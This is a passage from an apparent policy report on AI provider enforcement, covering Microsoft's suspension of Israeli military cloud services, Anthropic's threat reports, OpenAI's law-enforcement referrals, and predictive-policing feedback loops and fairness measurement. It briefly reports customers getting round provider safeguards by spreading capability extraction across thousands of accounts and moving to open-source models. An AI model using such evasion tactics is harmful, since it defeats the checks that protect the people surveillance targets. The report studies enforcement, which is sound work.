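Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company does not open customers' content in this type of investigation, because it has promised them privacy. The investigators instead searched Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it was disabling some of the ministry's subscriptions to its services.

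The final report, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, did not change these findings. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but has not published the ministry's answer. Microsoft never confirmed that the files contained intercepted calls, which it could not have done without opening them. The AP therefore went further than Microsoft when it reported that the review "determined" that the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance.

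Microsoft followed much of the procedure above. It restricted the services that its evidence concerned, explained why and heard the customer. But it took seven weeks to act on a public allegation. The Guardian's follow-up, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the allegation's publication. Its sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

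*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli news reports in which military officials said the unit had backed up its data before the suspension and lost no operational capability. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the effect, but the suspension probably made the programme more expensive or less convenient without ending it.

### What outside sources added

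Smith thanked the Guardian and noted that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. That explains why the company did not know what was in the recordings, but not why its first review found nothing. The evidence Microsoft cited in September came from its own business records, which the earlier reviewers could presumably have searched too. The Guardian had also relied partly on Microsoft's own documents.

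The journalists also gave Microsoft a more precise question to investigate. Checking whether one unit's storage in one country is consistent with an archive of phone calls is much easier than working out from invoices and interviews whether a defence ministry is harming anyone. Microsoft described the August allegations as "additional and precise".

Microsoft's Israeli office may not have told headquarters everything it needed to know. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives there were not supposed to know exactly what the data were, but could easily guess after hearing that the unit had run out of server space for audio files. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft Israel had left after an investigation by the parent company, which placed the office under Microsoft France. Headquarters had examined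 whether the office was open enough about the ministry's use of Microsoft systems, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

Microsoft's summary does not mention these departures. It announces five changes:

- stricter checks before national-security contracts
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries
- regular reviews of its policies as circumstances change
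- clearer guidance for staff
- a new channel for employees' concerns, which they can use anonymously

The review of clearances may be more important than it sounds, because employees with clearances may learn things about a customer that they are not allowed to tell headquarters. In a letter of 7 May 2026, the digital-rights group EFF and four other organisations asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. The summary that followed gives the findings in a few sentences, with none of the underlying evidence.

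Outside reports also matter in less dramatic cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The analysis covered operational incidents, so the share for misuse could be quite different. But a customer that breaks the rules on purpose has a reason to hide it, so informants matter more. In the lending example, an applicant may suspect that no one read his file but has probably never heard of the software company. The lender's notice about AI should therefore tell applicants where to complain, and the contract should require the lender to pass complaints about the tool on to the software company.

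### Whether the work could simply move

The AP asked Microsoft how it would stop the Israeli military from moving the surveillance to any of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions it controlled. Microsoft declined to answer, according to SecurityWeek. Hossam Nasr, an organiser with the protest group No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision an unprecedented win but objected that it affected only a few services for one unit.

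Microsoft said it had discussed with the ministry the steps it was taking to ensure compliance, but did not describe them. It said its other work, including on cybersecurity, would continue. According to a Globes report cited by The Decoder, the ministry has already moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google and wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

Leaving unrelated services running was proportionate, since office software is not used to store millions of phone calls. But the critics are right that Microsoft needs some way to check that the work has not moved. It could do this without opening any files, by looking for other ministry subscriptions whose storage or translation use jumped after the cut-off. Microsoft has not disclosed whether it does so.

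No such check would reveal that a customer had moved to another company's cloud. Providers could warn one another, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate. But a mistaken warning could shut an innocent customer out of much of the market.

Berger argues that a company holding a security agency's data must be extremely careful before it ends access, or governments will stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. But he also thinks companies can provide a useful check, because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies. He proposes that companies publish clear policies beforehand. A customer that knows what will lead to suspension can avoid it, and can't easily claim later that the company invented the rule.

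### A breach the provider found itself

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), which covers the September threat report, says Anthropic detected the project before the platform was operational. In the Microsoft case, by contrast, the unit had reportedly been storing calls since 2022.

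The two providers differed in how much of the work they could see. Somebody who builds software with Claude sends the model instructions and code, so the requests may reveal the purpose. Microsoft was storing files that it had promised not to open. Anthropic also risked less by acting, because it was banning one account, whereas Microsoft was dealing with a ministry that bought many of its products.

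Another case in the report shows why investigators need to link accounts. Internazionale reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and accused them of extracting Claude's capabilities to improve Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 900 per account. A busy but honest business could easily send that many, so the total looks suspicious only after investigators have linked the accounts.

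Banning accounts did not always stop the misuse. In Mali, a consultant for the national security authorities had used Claude to build a system that compiled dossiers from mobile operators' data. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the surveillance operations it found, but the government ran its platform locally with other models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some users had switched to open-source models when the company's safeguards or enforcement created too much friction.

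These cases do not prove that Anthropic detects misuse better than Microsoft does. Anthropic chose which cases to publish and describes them as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. The public learned of the Microsoft case because journalists found it. A fair comparison would need to include the surveillance projects that Anthropic missed, and perhaps nobody outside those projects knows about them.

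### What developers publish about enforcement

Outsiders can start with what companies say they do. In July 2026 *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compared the public safety frameworks of 11 developers, looking for explicit descriptions of several practices:

| Practice | Developers that explicitly describe it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of users | 7 of 11 |
| Monitoring of the model's outputs | 6 of 11 |
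| Channels for outside reports | 6 of 11 |
| Escalation and whistle-blowing | 4 of 11 |
| Downstream attribution | 2 of 11 |

The two developers credited with downstream attribution are Microsoft and NVIDIA. Microsoft offers customers a tool for monitoring their own AI applications, and NVIDIA puts watermarks in its models' outputs so that others can recognise them. Neither practice would by itself let a laboratory trace a breach to one lender among the customers of a software company it supplies, as the term "downstream attribution" might suggest.

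The survey covers only what companies wrote in one type of document. For instance, it found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, yet Anthropic publishes reports about users it has caught and banned. The survey is useful for finding questions to ask a provider, but it can't show whether enforcement works.

### Why 200 referrals prove little

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no number of users or conversations. The company also did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

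Without such figures, the same count could describe very different systems. Suppose 250 users posed a real danger that quarter and OpenAI's 200 referrals included 190 of them. OpenAI would have caught 76% of the dangerous users and referred 10 harmless people. If 2,000 users were dangerous and the 200 referrals included only 50 of them, OpenAI would have caught 2.5% and given the police the names of 150 harmless people. An increase next quarter could likewise result from more violence, more users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

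Providers also do not refer some serious cases to the authorities. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who asked for these recipes but did not report any of them to the authorities. The law did not require OpenAI to report them.

OpenAI linked, as support, to a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. After 54 days in custody, he was released with an electronic bracelet and forbidden to approach his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may well have protected a child, but the case is unresolved. If the lawyer is right, it also shows why a provider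 should preserve both sides of a conversation, since a remark can read very differently without the answer that prompted it.

OpenAI gives more context in its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, which shows that in the second half of 2025 it received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62 (83%). Readers can tell from these figures how often OpenAI complied, but not whether it should have. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 content requests and more than 126,000 reports of suspected child exploitation, but its headline figures do not cover bans or appeals.

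Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts the company banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. Two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malware. This breakdown helps security teams, but an outsider can't tell from it whether Anthropic banned most of the attackers or only the careless ones.

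OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, though according to Rijo it has not committed to particular metrics.

### Figures a useful report would contain

| Figure | What an outsider could judge from it |
|---|---|
| Active accounts, by type of customer | How common alerts and breaches are |
| Alerts, investigations and confirmed breaches | How many alerts were correct |
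| Warnings, limits, suspensions and terminations, by rule broken | Whether responses match the seriousness of the breach |
| Source of each case: the provider, the customer or an outsider | How much the provider depends on journalists and complaints |
| Time from the first breach to detection, and from detection to action | How long the harm continued |
| Appeals received, decided and upheld | How often the provider admits a mistake |
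| Share of test accounts caught | How much misuse the provider misses |
| Banned customers found again under another account | Whether bans last |
| Other customers and end users who lost access | What enforcement costs people who broke no rule |

Missed misuse is the hardest of these to measure. For a common breach such as rushed loan reviews, the software company can inspect a random sample of lenders. Sampling unflagged accounts works poorly for rare misuse, because if 100 accounts in a million break a rule, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one of them. A provider could instead hire testers to break the rules from ordinary-looking accounts. If it catches 30 of 50 testers, it has some evidence that it detects about 60% of that kind of misuse, although real offenders may be better at hiding.

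Appeal figures are also hard to interpret. A provider that upholds few appeals may be making accurate decisions, or it may give customers too little information to defend themselves. Small customers may leave without appealing.

### Wrongful suspension against missed misuse

A provider that suspends customers on weaker evidence will stop more misuse but punish more innocent customers. One way to set the threshold for suspension is to compare the expected harm on each side. Let *p* be the probability that the breach is real, *H* the harm a suspension would prevent if the breach is real, and *W* the harm it would do if the breach is not. Suspension is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *H*).

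If the misuse and a mistaken suspension would do equal harm, the provider should suspend only when a breach is more likely than not. If the misuse would do nine times as much harm, a probability just above 10% is enough. This supports acting quickly on a suspected plan to kill someone and being much more patient with a lender whose officers seem to be rushing.

Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the comparison helps a provider notice factors it would likely leave out. *H* covers only the harm that a suspension would actually prevent, so it shrinks if the customer can resume the work elsewhere within days. *W* includes harm to people outside the dispute, such as applicants waiting for a loan. A milder response can be better than either suspending the customer or doing nothing. If the software company removes one-click confirmation while it investigates, it prevents much of the possible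 harm, with little harm to the lender if it is innocent.

A provider's financial interests may distort how much evidence it requires before suspending a customer. It loses revenue when it suspends a large customer, while most of the harm from missed misuse falls on people who pay it nothing, so it is likely to demand too much evidence against its largest customers. It may demand too little against small ones, because suspending them loses it almost nothing. Reports that break down suspensions and successful appeals by customer size would help outsiders detect this bias.

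## How feedback loops entrench unfair treatment

Unfairness that breaks no rule can last for years, partly because a tool's decisions determine much of the data that people later use to check and retrain it. If the tool starts with a mistake, its decisions may prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake, or may produce evidence that seems to confirm it.

Researchers have explained this mechanism most fully for predictive policing, which some acceptable-use terms forbid. Police patrol where their records show crime, then add what they find there to those records.

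### A patrol that chooses between two areas

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop with a standard urn model from probability theory. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the city's only patrol goes to the matching area. If the patrol finds an incident there, someone adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

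If nA incidents have been recorded in A and nB in B, the patrol goes to A with probability nA/(nA + nB). It finds an incident with probability rA in A and rB in B. The officers in this model have no prejudices and find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

Suppose the two areas have equal crime, with rA and rB both 0.5, but the record starts with 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. The next day, the chance of a new entry for A is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the chance of one for B is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. On average, A receives 60% of the new entries, the same as its share of the old ones, so its expected share stays at 60% although the correct share is 50%. More data does not help, because the patrols collect it in the same wrong proportions. If the police had chosen the area by coin toss each morning, A's share of the record would have moved towards 50%.

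Individual cities would vary around this average. Ensign and colleagues show that A's final share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting record. If that record is 60 and 40, A's share would end up between 50% and 70% in most cities. If it is 6 and 4, the range is much wider, and B would end up with the larger record in about a quarter of cities. A system's long-run behaviour therefore depends more on luck in the first few weeks when it starts with less data.

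The loop does more damage when crime rates differ. Let rA be 0.6 and rB be 0.5, so that A's true share is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. A's record grows in proportion to rA × nA and B's in proportion to rB × nB. Dividing one growth rate by the other and solving gives the average path:

nB = 40 × (nA/60)^(rB/rA)

| Incidents recorded in A | Incidents recorded in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
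| 6,000 | about 1,860 | 76% |
| 6,000,000 | about 587,000 | 91% |

Area A's share of patrols tends to 100%. Police find slightly more crime per visit to A, and they also visit A more often, so its higher rate enters the record repeatedly. Ensign and colleagues point out that even with rates of 10% and 11%, every patrol would eventually go to the area with the 11% rate.

Reaching the second row of the table takes about 13,500 patrols, which is 37 years at one a day but less than two years at 20 a day. The third row takes about 11 million patrols. The process is faster if the system deletes old records, because recent finds then count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in two areas with data from Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Nearly all patrols ended up in one area, which should have received 57% of them.

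### Correcting the record

Ensign and colleagues repair the loop by discarding some of what the patrols find. When a patrol finds an incident in A, the system adds it to the record only with a probability equal to B's current share, and the reverse for a find in B. With a record of 60 to 40, it keeps 40% of the finds from A and 60% of those from B. The chance of a new entry on any day is then:

- for A: nA/(nA + nB) × rA × nB/(nA + nB)
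- for B: nB/(nA + nB) × rB × nA/(nA + nB)

Both lines contain the same two shares, which cancel when one line is divided by the other, leaving the ratio rA to rB. New entries therefore arrive in the true proportion whatever the record looks like, and the original 100 entries matter less as more are added. After 1,000 new entries, A's expected share would be about 55% with the unequal rates above, and 51% if the areas had equal crime.

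This method throws away about half of all finds when patrols are split 60 to 40, and more than four-fifths when they are split 90 to 10. A less wasteful version keeps every find but gives less weight to finds from areas that police patrol more often, as survey statisticians do when they have interviewed some groups more heavily than others. Either way, someone must record how likely a patrol was to go to each area, and every area must get some patrols.

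The correction changes only the data fed into the forecasting software, so a customer could apply it without seeing the supplier's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it over 300 simulated years on the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American sellers of such software. The forecasts varied wildly from one run to the next without the correction, but when it was applied they fluctuated around the correct proportion, still with some noise.

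### What reports from residents change

Police records also include crimes that residents report, whether or not a patrol is nearby. If these reports match the true crime rates, they bring the record closer to those rates. In the example with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, A's share settles at about 57% if reports and patrol finds count equally, close to the true 55%. If reports count only a tenth as much, it settles at 71%. The correction should apply only to crimes that patrols find, since the reports do not depend on where the police went.

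But crime reports may not match true crime rates. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but victims report 60% of it in one and 30% in the other. The record will show twice as much crime in the first area, and correcting for patrols will not change that. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated this in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, using a survey of crime victims in Bogotá. Forecasts based only on victims' reports moved patrols away from districts with high crime and low reporting, so some residents received too much policing and others too little.

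Police behaviour can also change how much people report. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites an estimate that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. A system that relies on residents' reports would record such a drop in calls as a fall in crime.

### The Oakland simulation

The urn is an abstraction, but the same question can be studied with real police records. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a commercial algorithm, published by PredPol, on records of drug crime in Oakland. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents that matches the city's demographics. According to this estimate, people used drugs at similar rates across the city, but two largely non-white,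 low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records to select places for extra patrols on each day of 2011. The patrols would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups.

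In that test, the algorithm reproduced a bias that was already in the record. The patrols added nothing to the record, so these figures don't prove a feedback loop, though they are often quoted as proof of one. Lum and Isaac examined the loop in a second simulation, in which police discovered 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and those discoveries went into the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted places and the rest of the city then kept growing. This shows how the algorithm responds to extra discoveries, but the 20% was an assumption, so it doesn't show how much more crime Oakland's officers would have discovered.

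PredPol objected that its forecasts do not use arrests or drug offences. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study's data were a version of the police department's crime reports. Isaac added that they chose drug crime because they could compare it with the health survey. He also cited emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the company did predict drug crime. The objection still matters for burglary or car theft, where victims supply most of the data and patrols have less influence on the record.

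### Five places where a loop can close

A system's decisions can affect its later data in several ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts these feedback loops by what the decision changes.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system or applies to it | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so it collects even less speech like theirs |
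| Individual | The person | A news feed shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A borrower repays a loan and her credit score rises |
| Model | The data for training or testing the model | An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them |
| Outcome | The result that the system tries to predict | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

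The police patrols are an example of a model loop. A lending tool can have all five types of loop at once, since a refusal may also discourage an applicant's neighbours from applying and deny the applicant a chance to build a credit history. Some loops arise because people respond strategically. For example, an applicant may open several credit lines to improve her score, even though she is no better able to repay.

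Different types of feedback loop need different repairs. Reweighting the training data can help with a model loop, but it does not help a borrower who is defaulting because the tool's forecast led to a higher interest rate.

### The loans that nobody observes

The lender only learns whether an applicant repays if it approves the loan. Researchers call such data *selective labels* because the outcome, or label, exists only for the cases someone selected.

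Suppose the lender approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 90%. The tool puts seasonal workers at 85%, although 93% of them would repay. The lender refuses them all, so next year's data contain nothing that could raise the estimate. The tool also puts recent graduates at 93%, although only 85% would repay. The lender approves them, some default, and retraining soon lowers the estimate.

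The lender can therefore use its data to correct mistakes that favoured applicants, but many of the mistakes that harmed them remain. Ordinary performance figures will not reveal this. If 93% of approved borrowers repay, the lender may conclude that the tool works well, even though that figure includes no seasonal workers.

A fixed cut-off is in one way worse than the urn, where the neglected area still received an occasional patrol. It can leave a group with no observations, so the correction by Ensign and colleagues has nothing to reweight. Someone has to obtain the missing outcomes, perhaps by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off or by checking whether refused applicants repaid a loan elsewhere. The first method costs money when borrowers default. The second fails if the other lenders use the same tool, because they will have refused the same people. A software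 company that sells to a whole industry can therefore unintentionally remove this evidence of its tool's mistakes.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Selective labels hide outcomes, and predictions can also change them. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower has a high risk of default and charges a higher interest rate to cover that risk, which makes default more likely.

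Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining the model, which Perdomo and colleagues describe as a repeated step. Let θ be the current model and D(θ) the data that result when people act on its predictions. The company finds the model with the smallest error on D(θ) and deploys it, which produces new data. The process stops at a *stable* model, which already has the smallest error on the data it produces. An *optimal* model has the smallest error of all when each model is measured on the data it produces, and the two may differ.

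Suppose 5% of a group of borrowers would default at the lender's lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest rate enough to add half a point to actual defaults. If the tool first predicts that 20% will default, 15% do. Retraining lowers the prediction to 15%, and 12.5% default. With further retraining, both figures settle at 10%. The prediction is then accurate, but twice as many borrowers default as would at the lowest interest rate.

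An auditor who compared forecasts with results would find nothing wrong, even though half of those defaults happen only because of the interest rate. The result is also poor by a common measure of forecasting error, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment). That error is 0.09 at the stable point, but it would be 0.05 if the tool predicted no defaults and everyone paid the lowest rate. Retraining doesn't reveal this, because it uses only data from borrowers who paid the higher rate. The lender might still prefer the higher rate if the extra interest earned more than the defaults cost.

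The optimal model may leave the people it assesses no better off than the stable one. In Perdomo and colleagues' example of predicting a biased coin toss, the optimal model makes more extreme predictions than the stable one. Because the predictions influence the coin, exaggerating them makes the result easier to predict. A lender that optimised only for accuracy could in principle do the same by making doubtful borrowers certain to default.

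Repeated retraining does not always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. In the loan example, if each point of predicted risk added more than a point of defaults, every round of retraining would raise borrowers' predicted risk further. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of these conditions fails.

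Cut-offs often cause such failures, because a tiny change in a score can reverse a decision. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although the best answer is ½. Something similar could happen if a lender offered debt advice only in districts that the tool marked as risky. If the advice worked, defaults would fall and the retrained tool would mark the district as safe. The lender would then withdraw the advice, and defaults would rise again.

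### Loops through a language model

The model in the lending example does not change with every loan, because the laboratory trains it mainly on general text and never receives the repayment records. A loop can still form in what the software company builds around the model. If the company's code shows the model past loans as examples, they will all be loans that the lender approved. If the company *fine-tunes* the model (trains it further on a narrower set of data), it may use loan officers' decisions as the correct answers, but the officers saw the tool's score before they decided. If an officer confirms every score within two seconds, the tool's old mistakes look like human judgement, and the next version learns from them.

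Feedback loops can also entrench unfair treatment in hiring. Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, discusses an automated hiring tool that Amazon abandoned. Reuters reported that the tool had marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Gebru argues that such a tool selects people whom the workplace already favours, that they then succeed partly because of that favour, and that their success becomes further evidence for choosing people like them. Amazon's tool came before today's language models, but an employer that fine-tuned a language model on its past hires could create the same loop.

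Applicants may also use language models to write their applications. If a scoring model happens to give higher scores to writing in the style these models produce, more of the successful applications will be in that style, and a company that trains the next version on them will strengthen the bias. An applicant who describes the same finances in her own imperfect English would fall further behind with each version.

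Another loop forms when a company trains a model on text that an earlier model wrote. Suppose 1% of a lender's original credit assessments treat a career break for childcare as harmless, and the company trains each new version on 200 assessments written by the last one. As in the urn with equal rates, the expected share stays at 1%. But a batch of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no such assessment, which would leave the next version with no example to learn from. If each version copied the proportions in its batch and nobody added other text, the view would eventually disappear in 99 cases out of 100 and become the only view left in the other.

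A real model also draws on its general training, so it would not lose the idea this completely. But the calculation shows why rare cases are the most vulnerable. Researchers call this problem *model collapse* when it affects a model's whole output. The company can prevent a permanent loss by including assessments that people wrote without the tool in every round of training. Those assessments become harder to get once all the lender's officers start from the tool's draft.

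### Whether loops always amplify bias

Gebru describes runaway loops that worsen existing social biases, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) concludes that an algorithm like PredPol "not only calcifies such bias, but also enhances it". In the urn model, however, when crime rates are equal, the loop on average preserves the original error without increasing it.

A loop can reduce an error for a while. Suppose A again starts with 60 of the 100 recorded incidents, but B now has more crime, with rates of 0.5 in A and 0.6 in B, so A's true share is 45%. On the average path, A's recorded share falls from 60% to 45% by the time the record contains about 2,500 incidents, then keeps falling towards zero. Anyone who checked the system only when the share was near 45% would think it had corrected itself, which is a reason to measure a live system repeatedly.

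Some feedback loops permanently remove bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video service that at first underestimated one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the service recorded what people actually clicked on, the error shrank to almost nothing. But when they simulated users leaving because the service recommended nothing to them, the less interested group fell from half of all users to 9%. The service kept receiving accurate information about the people it had misjudged in the first simulation, but not in the second, because those people had left.

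Patrols may also prevent crime, an effect the urn model leaves out. If they do, the record in a heavily patrolled area could grow more slowly, which would weaken the loop. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, tested this in Pittsburgh, where police patrolled small areas that a forecast had selected. Over 12 months, those areas had 25% less serious violent crime than comparable areas without the extra patrols. Akpinar and colleagues report that officers made only four arrests in about 20,000 patrols, so the patrols produced little arrest data that could feed a loop. The officers had instructions to engage with residents and avoid aggressive enforcement, and the forecasts used reported crimes and emergency calls. A department that judged its officers by their arrests might get a very different result.

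The most direct field test of racial bias in predictive policing took place in Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in which officers received a daily map of places to patrol. Each day's map was chosen at random to come from either an algorithm or a police analyst. The share of arrests by racial group did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests in the mapped places were roughly twice as high on days when officers used the algorithm's map, but crime there was also about twice as high.

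This is evidence against the claim that the software made arrests more biased than the analysts did, though PredPol's founders helped produce it. It does not show that either method was fair, since the analysts may have had the same bias. The trial also could not show a loop building up over years, because the two methods alternated daily in the same districts and the algorithm used crimes reported mostly by the public.

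Most evidence on long-run effects still comes from simulations. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. They compared PredPol's method with two versions of hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places where crimes have clustered. PredPol's method had the smallest racial gap in policing relative to crime in six of the eight sets. But it made policing more unequal between neighbourhoods over time in all eight, while one version of hot-spot policing did so in six and the other in three.

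When the algorithm used only aggravated assaults, it shifted police towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used all crimes, it mostly shifted them towards white ones. Where the racial gap narrowed, it did so because police attention was moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, much as A's share passed through the correct value in the example above. Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crimes as all crimes, assumed that residents everywhere reported 40% of them, and left out any deterrent effect, so their figures are not a forecast for Baltimore. But their comparison suggests that a city cannot escape the loop just by abandoning the software, because police who went back to hot-spot maps would still collect much of their data where they already expected to find crime.

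## Measuring bias in a system already in use

If fairness depends on context, as Lewicki and colleagues argue, a test before release cannot settle whether a scoring tool treats one lender's applicants fairly. Somebody has to measure fairness where the system is in use. How much a customer can measure or adjust depends on the kind of service it buys:

| Service | What the customer controls | Typical fairness problem |
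|---|---|---|
| Platform that builds a model automatically | The training data and the goal | The platform picks the most accurate model, even if a fairer one is almost as accurate |
| Ready-made model behind an API | What it sends to the model | The model may work badly for the customer's own population |
| Fully managed service, such as a hiring package | Almost nothing | The supplier chooses the definition of fairness, and outsiders can rarely test the product |

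Lewicki and colleagues tested services of the first two kinds. When they gave Microsoft's model-building platform a public set of German credit records, the model it ranked best was up to 12% more biased between the sexes than an alternative. They also tested age estimates from Amazon's face-analysis API. Its average error for Asian faces was about 8 years, similar to its error for other groups, but that average combined an error of 5 years for Asian people under 60 with an error of 20 years for older ones.

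In the lending example, the software company builds on a ready-made model, and the lender buys something close to a fully managed service. The lender can change very little, but it has the records of decisions and repayments needed to measure bias.

### What to count, and for whom

The lender and the software company first have to choose which outcome to measure. Approval rates alone may not be enough, because a tool could approve two groups equally often and still lead to smaller loans or higher interest rates for one of them. It also helps to count people at each step, from application to final decision, because two groups can have similar overall results but different results at individual steps.

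Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send shortlists to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, it shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men. It shortlisted men and women at similar rates for part-time and low-paid jobs.

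The records contained no qualifications or work experience, so these gaps do not prove discrimination. Galdón-Clavell also could not tell whether the gaps came from the platform or the staff, because TalentClue had not disclosed how it ranks candidates and the agency kept no record of the keywords its staff searched for. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside assessors examine how people build and run a system throughout its life, as well as its results. In Barcelona, such an assessor could have asked the agency years earlier to start recording the keywords.

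The lender must next choose which groups to compare. Discrimination law covers some, and the lender should add any others that its tool might plausibly misjudge, such as seasonal workers. Combinations of characteristics, such as sex and age, also matter. In Barcelona, the gap between men and women was widest at ages 46 to 55, where the agency shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. But each further division leaves fewer people to count. Only 285 records belonged to non-binary candidates, and about ten of these (3.5%) led to a shortlist.

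A supplier with many customers must also decide whether to combine their data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications that 156 employers had screened with software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model either recommended them or did not. Across all jobs, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which passes the American *four-fifths rule*. That rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

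Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each job separately. Of the 772 jobs with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 that was unlikely to be due to chance. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to these jobs. The researchers could not measure how good the applicants were or whom the employers hired, but American guidelines assess discrimination job by job. The combined figures had hidden the problem, so a software company should likewise calculate results for each lender before it combines them.

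### Which measure of fairness

Three measures are common. *Selection rates* show how often the system approves people in each group. *Error rates* show how often it makes mistakes in each group, such as refusing people who would have repaid. *Calibration* means that a score has the same meaning for every group, so that among applicants with an estimated 90% chance of repaying, about 90% in each group repay.

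These measures can conflict. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the tool approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, whichever group they belong to:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Applicants approved | 760 (76%) | 620 (62%) |
| Good borrowers refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
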